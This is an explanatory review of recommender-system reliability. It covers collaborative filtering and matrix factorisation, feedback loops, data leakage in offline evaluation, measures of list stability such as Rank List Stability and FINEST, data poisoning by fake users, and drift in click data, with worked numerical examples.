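# Reliability and stability of recommendation models under changing data and attack

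## How a recommendation model learns, serves and is retrained

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Video sites, online shops, music services and news apps all use one. Its recommendation model computes a score for each pairing of a user and an item, and the system shows each user the items with the highest scores. The model computes these scores from records of what people watched, bought, skipped or rated, so its reliability depends on those records. Tastes and catalogues change after training, and anyone who can open an account can add entries to the records. Research on the reliability of recommenders is about how well the recommendations hold up under these changes and additions.

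Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the modern field to the early 1990s. In 1992 researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that drew on other readers' opinions of a message. Two years later GroupLens automated the idea for news by finding readers whose past ratings resembled a given user's and recommending what those readers had rated highly. The task was to fill in the blanks of a large table with users as rows and items as columns, and most researchers still describe recommendation that way. Early systems predicted star ratings, but current ones mostly produce a top-K list, the K highest-scored items for a user, because the order of the list decides what the user sees.

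### Learning from clicks

Take a video site with three users and three videos, whose log so far looks like this:

| | Bread baking | Cake decorating | Motorbike repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | |
| Ben | 1 | | |
| Carla | | 1 | 1 |

Each 1 is an interaction, one logged act of a user on an item. Users of this site don't give star ratings, so the model has only implicit feedback, which consists of views, clicks and purchases used as evidence of opinion. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. A blank may mean that Ben dislikes motorbikes or that he has never come across the video. A 1 doesn't always reflect the user's own taste either. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), gives the examples of an accidental click and a present bought for somebody else.

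Which video should the site show Ben next? Collaborative filtering answers from the behaviour of other users, without any knowledge of what the videos contain. In its user-based form, the model scores a video for Ben by adding up what similar users did with it, each weighted by similarity:

$$f(u,i) = \sum_{v} w_{u,v}\, r(v,i)$$

$r(v,i)$ is 1 if user $v$ watched item $i$, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity of users $u$ and $v$. Cosine similarity is a common choice for this weight. When every recorded entry is 1, it equals the number of videos both users watched, divided by the square root of the product of their individual totals. Ben has watched one video and Ana two, and they share one, so their similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Ben and Carla share none, so their similarity is 0. Cake decorating therefore scores 0.71 for Ben, and motorbike repair scores 0.

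The item-based form compares columns instead of rows. Bread and cake have two viewers each and share one, which gives a similarity of 0.5; bread and motorbikes share none. Since Ben watched the bread video, cake again ranks above motorbikes for him. The choice of form affects stability. On a site with far more users than items, each item collects many more interactions than each user does, so similarities between items change slowly and the operator can recompute them less often.

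Both forms fail where the table is nearly empty. A video uploaded this morning has no viewers yet, so the model cannot use viewing data to compare it with other videos. This problem is known as cold start, and operators usually address it by using descriptions, genres and other information about the item itself.

### Matrix factorisation

By the mid-2000s many researchers had moved to matrix factorisation. The model gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, a vector, and the score is the dot product of the two: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. With two numbers per vector, picked by hand here to keep the sums easy, the site's scores might be:

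| | Bread (0.9, 0.0) | Cake (0.7, 0.4) | Motorbike (0.0, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.0, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Ben (0.8, 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Carla (0.3, 1.0) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Ben's score for cake is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.60, well above his 0.09 for motorbikes. Castells and Jannach point out that the dimensions a real model learns usually have no plain meaning, such as "baking" for the first number here and "machines" for the second.

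Training finds the vectors. It starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to shrink a cost, in the basic version the squared gap between each logged value and the model's score, plus a penalty on large vectors:

$$\sum_{u,i} \left(r(u,i) - q_i \cdot p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|p\| + \|q\|\right)$$

where $p_u$ and $q_i$ are the user and item vectors and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A log that holds only ones creates a difficulty, since a model could fit it by scoring everything at 1. Engineers commonly get round this by assigning an assumed value to some or all of the blanks and giving those guesses a different weight. Another popular method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, trains on pairs and pushes a watched video above an unwatched one. With the vectors above, the modelled probability that bread outranks motorbikes for Ben is 1/(1 + e^−(0.72−0.09)), about 0.65, and training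 would push that figure up.

Because users and items share one set of equations, a click by one person changes the scores of others. Suppose Ben clicks on the motorbike video, which the model had scored at 0.09 for him, so the error is 0.91. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each vector a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the step adds half the error times the other party's vector, which is far too big for real use but easy to follow. The motorbike vector goes from (0.0, 0.9) to about (0.36, 0.95), and Ana's score for motorbike repair rises from 0.18 to 0.55, even though she did nothing. On a site with millions of users a single click has a much smaller effect, but the mechanism is the same, so a change in some users' tastes or a planted click also affects the scores of people who had no part in it.

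Many current systems replace the dot product with a neural network, which learns from the same sort of log but can fit more complicated patterns and take in text, images and the order of past clicks. Castells and Jannach see clear gains where data are massive or where sequence matters, but they note that old nearest-neighbour methods remain competitive elsewhere.

### From the log to the screen and back

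A real site cannot run its best model on every item for every visit. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube used one neural network to generate candidates and another to rank them. Later systems have added stages. *GRank* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual industrial cascade as retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking. It also reports on a new retrieval system that handles 50 billion requests a day for 400 million active users at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

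On such a site, the cycle runs roughly as follows. The servers log interactions, and a training job fits the model to the log. When Ben opens the app, retrieval cuts the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates. Most companies do this with a dot product because fast search methods exist for finding the item vectors that best match a user vector, but one fixed vector then has to cover all of Ben's interests. A ranking model then examines each candidate more closely and can weigh Ben's history differently for each. Sun and colleagues give the example of someone who has clicked on gaming laptops and office chairs. The laptops should count when the candidate is a computer mouse, and the chairs when it is a desk. Their ranker reads up to 1,000 items of a user's history, but only for the small set that survives retrieval. Later stages cannot recover an item that retrieval drops, so the candidate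 set limits how good the final list can be. Re-ranking and business rules determine the final order, and Ben sees a top-K list.

Ben's reaction to the list is logged and used in the next round of training, which comes sooner with some operators than with others. Generative systems for live streams train almost continuously, because an item may be gone within the hour. *TAGR* (2026), on Kuaishou's live-stream advertising, describes a platform that trains continually on small batches of fresh data and copies the updated parameters to the serving machines at intervals, so the model that answers a request is still slightly older than the newest data.

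At this scale, small changes matter a lot commercially. In live tests, the Kuaishou retrieval system raised total time in the main app by 0.160%, which Sun and colleagues present as a significant gain. An operator who agrees would therefore have reason to worry about a loss of the same size.

### The feedback loop

A recommendation model helps produce the data it will learn from next, to a greater degree than most machine-learning systems do. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes this as a loop of three steps, in which users generate data, the data train the model, and the model's output affects what users do. Suppose the site has room for one suggestion and shows Ben the cake video. If he watches it, the log gains one more sign that he likes baking but nothing about motorbikes, because he had no chance to click on one. The next model will predict his interest in the cake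 video with more confidence, but its predictions about what he wasn't shown will be no better.

In practice, a lot of this evidence is missing. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes an addition to the feed of Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, that recycles candidates which scored highly but were never shown. The interface also affects what gets logged. A shopper on Amazon can overlook a row of suggested products, whereas the short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) opens straight into a full-screen video that starts by itself and replays until the user scrolls on. Users of such a feed react to almost every recommendation, even if only by swiping it away, so the recommender determines most of what the log contains.

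Such a loop can make a model's estimates of people's tastes wrong. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a toy film site with two users. A recommender that acts on its own earlier estimates ends up treating the two users' tastes as the same and gives them similar films, while one that suggests films at random does not make this error. Random suggestions serve users poorly, so operators do not simply switch to them.

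The loop's effect on a whole population is harder to establish, since outsiders rarely get access to platform data and most of the evidence comes from simulation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender. Individual customers, mainly the medium and heavy buyers, ended up buying a wider range of items, while total demand became concentrated on fewer items under most of the recommenders tested. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the finding about individual customers. Its simulated users pick from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains after each period. The simulations started from the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and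 listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Individual consumption seemed more varied at the end of runs with higher adoption rates, but within a given run, where the adoption rate was fixed, it became less varied over time under every recommender tested.

Some of that decline in variety may come from habits built into the simulated users, so the recommender may contribute less than the headline result suggests. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mostly sets the starting level of variety and has little effect on how variety changes in the long run. When their simulated users choose for themselves, they draw 40% of their options from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular overall.

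### Measuring accuracy

To test a model offline, researchers hide part of the log, train on the rest, and check how highly the model ranks the interactions they hid. Four metrics recur in the literature:

- Hit ratio at K (HR@K) is the share of test cases in which a given item, usually the one the user really chose next, appears in the top-K list.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the position of the first correct item, so first place earns 1 and fourth place earns 0.25.
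- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each correct item a credit that shrinks with the logarithm of its position, then divides the total by the best total possible.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

The metrics can give very different scores to the same list. Suppose the model ranks 100 videos for Ben and the one he watches next is in second place. HR@1 is 0 and HR@10 is 1. The reciprocal rank is 0.5, NDCG is 0.63, and AUC is 0.99, because the right video ranked above 98 of the 99 others. A model can therefore have a high AUC even if its first suggestion is wrong every time. All four metrics measure accuracy at one moment, but not list stability, which is how little users' lists change when the training data change slightly.

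How researchers choose which interactions to hide for testing matters as much as the metric. Hiding them at random is convenient, but the model may then train on clicks from April and be tested on clicks from March, with training data that shows which videos were about to become hits. Castells and Jannach regard this as a leak of information from the future and consider it sounder to split by date, training on everything before a given day and testing on what came after. A split by date still leaves a bias in the log, since an earlier recommender influenced which items people had the chance to click.

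An A/B test is stronger than an offline test. The operator sends some live traffic to the new model and the rest to the current one, typically for weeks. Castells and Jannach report that offline and live results often agree weakly or not at all, so a gain in HR@K on an old dataset is modest evidence that a model will do better in service.

### Why past data are a poor guide to future data

Machine-learning models are usually tested on the assumption that training and future examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. If that holds, accuracy on data held out from training is a fair estimate of future accuracy. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for a program that sorts photographs of leaves, because its answer for one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

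A recommender violates the assumption that training data are independent draws from an unchanging source. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* shows formally that the recommendations and ratings collected at any step depend on those from all earlier steps. The source also changes, because users' tastes move on, new videos arrive, and the recommendations themselves can shift what users like. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) calls that last effect self-induced concept drift, since repeated exposure reinforces an interest, which then shows up in the training data. Anyone with an account, including people with something to sell, can also add interactions to the log.

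Stray clicks and shared accounts cause some error even under normal conditions. Problems beyond this background noise come from drift, deliberate manipulation and technical faults.

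## Measuring whether recommendations stay accurate and stable

A recommender can be stable in four separate ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a video site retrains its model every Monday. The first is whether the new model matches last week's accuracy on Monday. The second is whether it keeps that accuracy through Friday as new videos arrive. The third is whether a user's list stays mostly the same overnight when the user has done nothing since Sunday. The fourth is whether the model can prevent a seller with fifty fake accounts from getting a video into everyone's list.

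| Property | What researchers compare | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy now | The model's lists and what users chose next | HR@K, MRR, NDCG |
| Accuracy over time | Accuracy at different dates, or before and after retraining | Staleness; retention and plasticity |
| List stability | Lists from two models whose training data differ slightly | Rank List Sensitivity |
| Robustness under attack | Models trained with and without planted data | Change in accuracy, or in the rank of a promoted item |

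### Tests that leak the future

Accuracy is harder to measure than it looks, because leave-one-out splits, like random ones, can leak future data into training. Leave-one-out is the usual test for models that predict a user's next item. Researchers hide each user's last interaction and train on the rest. This keeps each user's history in order, but the training data can include other users' interactions from after the hidden one. If Ana last visited in March and Ben and Carla kept watching until June, the model predicts Ana's March choice with item vectors that Ben and Carla's later clicks have changed.

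*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) concludes that every split that ignores the common timeline leaks data. The problem is widespread, since fewer than 20% of the papers surveyed in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) split their data at a single point in time. *SplitLight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for inspecting datasets, reports that under leave-one-out splitting, the training and test periods overlapped almost completely and most test cases leaked.

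*Time to Split* (2025) found that leakage can also distort the ranking of models, which matters because researchers mainly use these tests to choose between them. Leakage doesn't always have this effect, though. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested a simple graph-based method under both leave-one-out and chronological splits. Under the chronological split, the method had the best accuracy on five of six datasets, in line with its leave-one-out results.

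In the chronological version of that test, the researchers sort all interactions by time, reserve the last tenth for testing, and then reserve the last tenth of the remainder for tuning the model's settings, which leaves 81% for training. The model predicts every interaction in the test period, given everything that came before it. This takes a lot of computation, but *Time to Split* found that predicting only each user's last interaction in the test period, or a random one, leads to much the same conclusions. The conclusions agree less well when the model predicts only each user's first interaction in that period, because the time gaps before those interactions are unrepresentative.

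Such a test measures how well a model performs in a period not covered by its training data, including on new items and new user habits. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) considers it the closest offline approximation to deployment and warns that it can produce large distribution shifts between training and test data. Those shifts are a reason to use the test when studying reliability.

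A score from a chronological split still needs careful interpretation. *SplitLight* found that when the last tenth of interactions is held out for testing, as is standard, every test user in two shopping datasets, Diginetica and Dressipi, is new to the model, as are 82.6% of test users in MovieLens-20M, a large set of film ratings. A low score on such data may reflect cold start and reveal little about changes in existing users' tastes. In the smaller MovieLens-1M, the last tenth of interactions spans more than two years, over 76% of the time the dataset covers, and few operators would go that long without updating a model.

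Splitting the data at a single point in time also gives only one accuracy score. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* recommends testing the model at successive points in time, giving it all earlier interactions and no later ones at each point. In prequential evaluation, the extreme form of this approach, each interaction is used first to test the model and then to train it. An operator can see from the resulting series of scores when accuracy fell.

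### Retention and plasticity

A retrained model may learn this month's patterns and lose some of last year's. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a way to measure both effects. They divide a log into two equal periods and train two models, the first on the earlier period only and the second on both. Each period has its own held-out test set, so there are four scores. Write $S_{m,t}$ for the score of model $m$ on the test set from period $t$. Then:

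$$\text{retention} = 1 - (S_{1,1} - S_{2,1}) \qquad \text{plasticity} = S_{2,2} - S_{1,2}$$

If the hit ratio on the old test set falls from 0.20 for the first model to 0.17 for the second, retention is 0.97. If the hit ratio on the new test set rises from 0.05 to 0.25, plasticity is 0.20. Lavoura and colleagues call retention "stability", but it measures accuracy on old patterns, not whether a user's list stays the same.

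Neither quantity is very informative unless something changed between the periods, and in real data nobody knows how much changed. The researchers therefore add their own change by giving new labels to a random half of the items that occur in the second period, so the training algorithm treats a book already in its data as a new item.

They tested this on five-star book reviews from Goodreads, with 2013 as the first period and 2014 as the second, and measured HR@20 for three algorithms: user-based KNN, which scores items by what similar users did; BPRMF, which is matrix factorisation trained with Bayesian Personalized Ranking; and NeuMF, a related neural method.

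| Algorithm | Retention | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| User-based KNN | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| BPRMF | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF | 1.008 | 0.276 |

A retention above 1 means the second model did better than the first on the old test set. User-based KNN gained 3.8 percentage points on the 2013 test set after also training on 2014 data. Lavoura and colleagues speculate that neighbourhood methods keep old patterns because they essentially memorise interactions, so new data don't overwrite anything. A factorisation model has to fit everything into a fixed set of short vectors, where newer patterns can replace older ones.

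Another possible explanation is the leak described above, which gives the second model data from 2014 when it predicts choices made in 2013. Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge the leak but argue that it is unlikely to affect the comparison, since all three algorithms receive the same data. This argument holds only if all three benefit equally from the later data. Lavoura and colleagues are working on a version of the protocol without the leak. They also suspect that relabelling half the items had a smaller effect than they intended.

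The results are preliminary and cover one dataset. After filtering, the dataset had 1,488 users, each with one test interaction per period. BPRMF's retention loss of 0.011 therefore represents about 16 users, and the difference in plasticity between BPRMF and NeuMF represents about 10. User-based KNN differs from the other two in plasticity by about 150 users, and this is the finding most likely to hold if the experiment is repeated.

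### How much the lists change

The accuracy scores so far depend only on where the right item is in the list. In a top-10 list with one right item, the other nine could all change without any effect on HR@10. To measure list stability, researchers train one model on the original data and another on slightly altered data, then compare the two lists for each test case. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, average the similarities:

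$$RLS = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \text{sim}(R_x, R'_x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test cases, and $R_x$ and $R'_x$ are the lists that the two models produce for case $x$. The same four researchers introduced this measure in 2022 as Rank List Sensitivity. That name is misleading because higher values mean more similar lists. *FINEST* calls the measure Rank List Stability.

Two similarity functions are common. Top-K Jaccard divides the number of items the lists share by the number of different items in the two lists together:

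$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two top-10 lists share 7 items, they contain 13 different items in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or about 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of each list that is shared because each replacement subtracts one from the numerator and adds one to the denominator.

Jaccard ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes account of it by computing the shared fraction of the first item, the first two, the first three and so on, and giving less weight to each further step:

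$$RBO(A,B) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

$A_{1:d}$ is the first $d$ items of list $A$, $n$ is the length of the lists, and $p$ is usually 0.9. This formula suits very long rankings, but *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) points out that two identical short lists do not score 1. With ten items and $p = 0.9$, they score only 0.65. Dividing the result by $1 - p^n$ corrects this and gives finite rank-biased overlap.

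The correction makes RBO easy to compare with Jaccard on the lists that share seven items. If the lists match in the first seven places and differ in the last three, finite RBO is 0.96. If they differ in the first three places and match in the last seven, it is 0.29. Jaccard is 0.54 in both cases, although a user who looks only at the top of the screen would see no change in the first case and entirely new items in the second.

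### One altered click

Along with the measure, the 2022 study presented CASPER, a method for finding the interaction that disturbs a model most when changed. CASPER builds a graph of the training data in which an arrow from one interaction to another means the first influences the second. It then selects the interaction with the most others downstream of it.

The researchers tested four models on four datasets, changing a single training interaction each time. They started the original and altered models from the same initial parameters so that randomness in training would not confuse the comparison. The recommendation lists changed for all users, including those with no connection to the altered interaction, but accuracy barely moved, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have missed the change. For one of the models, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a user's history step by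 step), the mean reciprocal ranks of the two versions were 0.8250 and 0.8241.

Oh and colleagues relate the effect to predictive multiplicity, the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but disagree on individual cases. A catalogue holds many items that would suit Ben about equally well, so a tiny change in the vectors can reorder them. Training rewards the model for ranking the next item correctly but only loosely determines the order of the others.

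Larger disturbances produce the same pattern. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, added fake users to the training data of two sequential models, with 1% to 20% as many fake users as real ones. Some fake users picked items at random, and others favoured popular items, unpopular items or a single film genre. NDCG for real users stayed fairly steady. On MovieLens data, about half of the recommended items stayed the same, but on Foursquare check-ins in New York and Tokyo, the new lists had almost nothing in common with the old. Betello does not describe a control run on unchanged data with a different random start, so part of the difference may come from retraining itself.

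Oh and colleagues argue that arbitrary changes to recommendation lists after retraining can annoy users, and that the stakes are higher when a system recommends housing, financial products or health care. They also found, using music histories from LastFM, that the fifth of users with the least accurate recommendations had less stable lists than the fifth with the most accurate. Stability is worth having only together with accuracy, since a site that always showed everyone the same ten videos would have perfectly stable lists.

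### Training a model to keep its lists

*FINEST* presents a method for making an already trained model less sensitive. It begins by storing the model's current lists as a reference. In each further round of training, it picks a random 1% of the interactions and deletes, replaces or adds to them. The model continues to learn to predict the next item from these altered data, and it also pays a penalty whenever its scores depart from the reference order. If $i_1, i_2, \ldots, i_{2K}$ are the first $2K$ items of a reference list and $s(i)$ is the score the model now gives to item $i$, the penalty for that list is:

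$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max(s(i_{k+1}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_1, 0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(s(i_{k+K}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_2, 0)$$

The first sum penalises the model when an item in the top $K$ catches up with the one above it. The second penalises it when an item from the next $K$ catches up with its counterpart in the top $K$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the margins the model must keep.

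Oh and colleagues then altered 0.1% of the training interactions and measured how much the recommendation lists changed, with and without FINEST. For TiSASRec, a model that takes account of the time between clicks, random deletions from the LastFM data gave a Jaccard similarity of 0.275 without FINEST, or about four shared items in ten. FINEST raised this to 0.659, or about eight in ten. With deletions chosen using CASPER, the LSTM's similarity rose from 0.172 to 0.335, so half of a typical list still changed. Tests on a third model with parts of FINEST removed suggest that its penalty contributes more than its simulated alterations.

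Accuracy did not fall, and on LastFM it rose slightly for all three models, with TiSASRec's mean reciprocal rank going from 0.154 to 0.164. The stabilising penalty does not account for all of the gain, because fine-tuning on altered data without it also improved accuracy.

The method's main drawback is computing time. It requires reference lists for every training case and 50 more passes through the data, after up to 100 to train the original model. It took 6.6 hours on a dataset of 10 million film ratings and 9.7 hours on one of 7.8 million interactions from the games shop Steam, where RBO rose from 0.763 to 0.853. Accuracy falls if too many interactions are altered or the penalty is weighted too heavily. Some lists should also change, and Oh and colleagues give the example of a new user with very few interactions, each of which should affect the recommendations. A penalty for departing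 from old lists could also slow a model's response to a real change in taste, although their experiments do not test this.

### Instability without retraining

Lists can also change when the model and the user's history stay the same. Some newer systems have a language model rerank a set of candidates, and the order in which the candidates arrive can alter the final ranking. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) addresses this weakness. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) tested two reranking methods by presenting the same 20 candidates from a film and television dataset in different orders. The right item moved into or out of the top ten between orders in about 27% of comparisons for one method and 35% for the other.

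These rates fell to 5% and 7.5% with 200 candidates, but the methods had not become more stable. With so many candidates, most users' correct item never reached the top ten in any order, so it could not drop out. Among users whose correct item reached the top ten at least once, the average change in NDCG was about as large as before.

*One Pass, Any Order* presents a reranker that restricts which parts of the input the language model can combine and gives every candidate the same positional information, so the order of the candidates makes almost no difference. Its accuracy remained competitive on film and book data.

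### Defining robustness

Researchers often use "robustness" for all of the above. Zhang and colleagues distinguish robustness in training, when someone alters the data a model learns from; in inference, when the input to a finished model varies, as with the shuffled candidates; and in evaluation, when the choice of metric varies. Their survey concentrates on training, and its formal definition covers that case. With $D^+$ for the training data, $D^-$ for the test data and $\Delta$ for an alteration of the training data, a recommender $f$ is robust if

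$$|f_{D^+}(D^-) - f_{D^+ + \Delta}(D^-)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \|\Delta\| \le \eta$$

A model is robust if no alteration up to size $\eta$ changes its performance by more than $\varepsilon$. A claim of robustness is incomplete without both numbers, because the change in performance might stay within $\varepsilon$ when 1% of interactions are false but exceed it at 5%.

It is hard to show that a recommender meets this definition, because the limit must hold "for all" alterations and an experiment can test only some of them. A single alteration that exceeds the limit disproves robustness, but even if a thousand stay within it, an attacker may find a worse one. Only a mathematical argument can cover every case, and certified bounds of this kind exist for some recommenders.

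Because the definition uses an absolute value, an alteration that improves accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ also violates it. This is reasonable if the aim is predictability, but an operator worried about losses would want to count only decreases in accuracy.

The definition also does not specify which performance measure to use, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two users who each receive three recommendations. After an alteration, one user's list gains a suitable item and the other's loses one. The overall hit ratio stays the same, although both lists have changed and one is worse.

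For a larger example, the researchers simulated 10% random misclicks in a news dataset and retrained two models, matrix factorisation and SASRec (a neural model that reads click sequences). SASRec lost less accuracy, with NDCG falling 16% compared with 22% for matrix factorisation, but it was much less robust when measured by how far its recommendations moved. Each user's new first recommendation had been somewhere in that user's old top 50 for only 25% of users with SASRec, compared with 65% with matrix factorisation.

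A promotion attack can succeed while average accuracy remains steady, so studies of such attacks also track the rank of the promoted item.

Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *RGRecSys*, take a wider view of robustness than altered training data. Their software toolkit tests a model under five conditions, which they demonstrate on 100,000 film ratings by 943 MovieLens users:

- Sub-population: they measure accuracy separately for women and men.
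- Distribution shift: they change the share of women in the test data from 26%, as in the training data, to 50%.
- Transformation: they alter the ages in users' profiles by up to 10%.
- Attack: they replace 10% of the training ratings with random values.
- Sparsity: they delete a quarter of each user's interactions.

No model was the most robust in every test. DSSM, a neural model that uses profile information, was among the least affected when the share of women changed and the most affected when ages were altered. Ovaisi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few trials on one small dataset, and present the figures as a demonstration of the software.

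The first two conditions overlap. All the models performed much worse for women than for men, so a test set with more women lowers the average even if nobody's recommendations get worse. If accuracy is 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, for example, the average is 0.374 with 26% women and 0.35 with 50%. An operator could find this weakness on the first day by measuring the two groups separately. The resampled test set contains only ratings from the original dataset, with no new films or changes in taste, so it cannot be used to measure how quickly a model loses accuracy once in use.

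## How changing users and items make a trained model less accurate

A recommender's log for any period consists of pairs (x, y). Here x stands for the features of one possible recommendation, such as the user, the item, the time of day and the user's recent clicks, and y is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The probability of a pair splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor p(x) describes which users visit the site and which items it offers, and p(y|x) describes how likely a click is given the features x. Training fits a model to p(y|x) as it was when the log was collected, and the fit is closest for values of x that were common then. Researchers call a later change in p(x) covariate shift and a later change in p(y|x) concept drift.

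Suppose a motorcycling magazine recommends the video site from the earlier examples and ten thousand of its readers join. In this example of covariate shift, nobody's taste has changed, but the motorbike vectors, which were trained on data from few users, now affect thousands of lists. Concept drift occurs if, for example, Ben buys a motorbike. He is then more likely to click the same video than before, and the model's score of 0.09 for that pair is too low.

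Covariate shift lowers accuracy when it moves towards users and items with little training data, because real models are less accurate there. It would not harm the probabilities of a model that was right for every input x.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on which features the model has. Many people order cooked meals at weekday lunchtimes and groceries at weekends. If x doesn't include the time, the probability that a given person clicks on a given shop differs between Tuesday and Saturday even though x is the same. If x does include the time, Saturday is a different value of x, and the model has already trained on many Saturdays. *Decoupled Temporal Encoding for Generative Recommendation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the time in a model for food-delivery ads in the Taobao app, where clicks peak at mealtimes and follow a different pattern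 at weekends. It adds signals for the hour, the weekday, the time since each past click and unusual traffic to a shop. The click rate rose by 1.8% in live tests.

| Change | Example | Factor mainly affected | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users and items | A shop adds its autumn range | p(x) | Vectors are missing or barely trained |
| Shifting popularity | A song spreads on social media | Both | Popularity counts are out of date |
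| Seasons | Coats replace swimwear | p(x) if the date is a feature, otherwise p(y\|x) | Summer click rates persist into autumn |
| Promotions | A half-price weekend | p(y\|x), unless price is a feature | Click probabilities are too low, then too high |
| Sudden news | A storm warning and torches | p(y\|x) | The training data contain no similar period |

Seasons and mealtimes recur, so a model with the right features can learn their effects in advance. The log may contain nothing like a storm warning, in which case the model can adjust only after people start clicking.

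### How a change reaches the model

Neural recommenders store each item's vector, called an embedding, in a row of a large table, and a new item has no trained row. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, measured ad turnover in Meta's advertising system. Half of the ads present on a given day were gone six days later, and an equal number of new ones had arrived. If ads leave at a constant rate, about 11% leave each day.

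Meta's model also has more items than its table can hold, over a billion once it includes three months of user history. Engineers commonly use random hashing, in which a formula assigns each item ID to one of a limited number of rows, so unrelated items share rows. When an ad retires, a new ad can take over its row, including the values trained for the old ad. Suppose an ad for motorbike insurance is assigned the row that used to represent bread baking, (0.9, 0.0). The model gives Ben a score of 0.72 for the ad, although it gave him 0.09 for the motorbike video. Training corrects the row only as people see the ad, and most ads get few views. In Meta's data, the most popular 0.1% of ads received a quarter of all impressions, and the least popular 94.4% shared another quarter.

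Zheng and colleagues replaced random IDs with IDs based on content. A separate model reads an ad's text, image or video and assigns it codes running from broad to narrow, such as food, then pizza, then pizza ads in English. A new pizza ad shares its first codes with retired pizza ads, so it starts with vectors that already reflect how people responded to those ads. Adding these features to the production system improved its online performance by 0.15% and made its predictions for the same item vary less, which the researchers consider important for advertisers' trust.

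Popularity counts go out of date faster than most other features. The burst signal that Jia and colleagues use is, leaving out a small constant,

$$\log\left(1 + \max\left(0, \frac{v - \bar{v}}{\bar{v}}\right)\right)$$

where $v$ is a shop's traffic in the same part of the previous day and $\bar{v}$ is its 30-day average for that part of the day. If a shop that usually gets 200 visits over lunch got 600 yesterday, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1. The one-day lag means that a promotion lasting a single day raises the signal only when it is over. For a sale that runs all week, the signal is useful from the second day.

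A change in demand can also make predicted click probabilities wrong without changing the order of items. If a public holiday doubles everyone's chance of clicking, a model that still predicts the old rates ranks items as well as before, but it is miscalibrated because every probability is half what it should be. Miscalibration matters in advertising, where systems often rank ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. Suppose one ad has a bid of $1.00 and a predicted click rate of 2%, and another has a bid of $0.50 and a predicted rate of 3%. The first ad wins with a score of 0.020 against 0.015. If a promotion has raised the second ad's true click rate to 5%, its score should be 0.025, and it should have won.

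### Two days of short video

In *SAGE-PAIR*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the change between two adjacent days in KuaiSAR-v2, a log from Kuaishou. They trained a two-tower model, which uses one neural network to compute user vectors and another to compute item vectors, on data from 22 to 26 May. They then tested it on 27 and 28 May without updating it, and averaged the results of three training runs.

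| | 27 May | 28 May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,122 | 12,443 | +23% |
| Items | 482,929 | 465,784 | −4% |
| Click rate | 0.519 | 0.525 | +0.006 |
| Macro-AUC | 0.5531 | 0.5468 | −0.0064 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.6667 | 0.6924 | +0.0257 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.6448 | 0.6476 | +0.0028 |

Only 48.8% of the users and 29.0% of the items on 28 May had also appeared the day before. The mix of broad video categories hardly changed, but the popularity of individual videos changed much more. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.0003 for categories and 0.381 for the popularity of individual videos.

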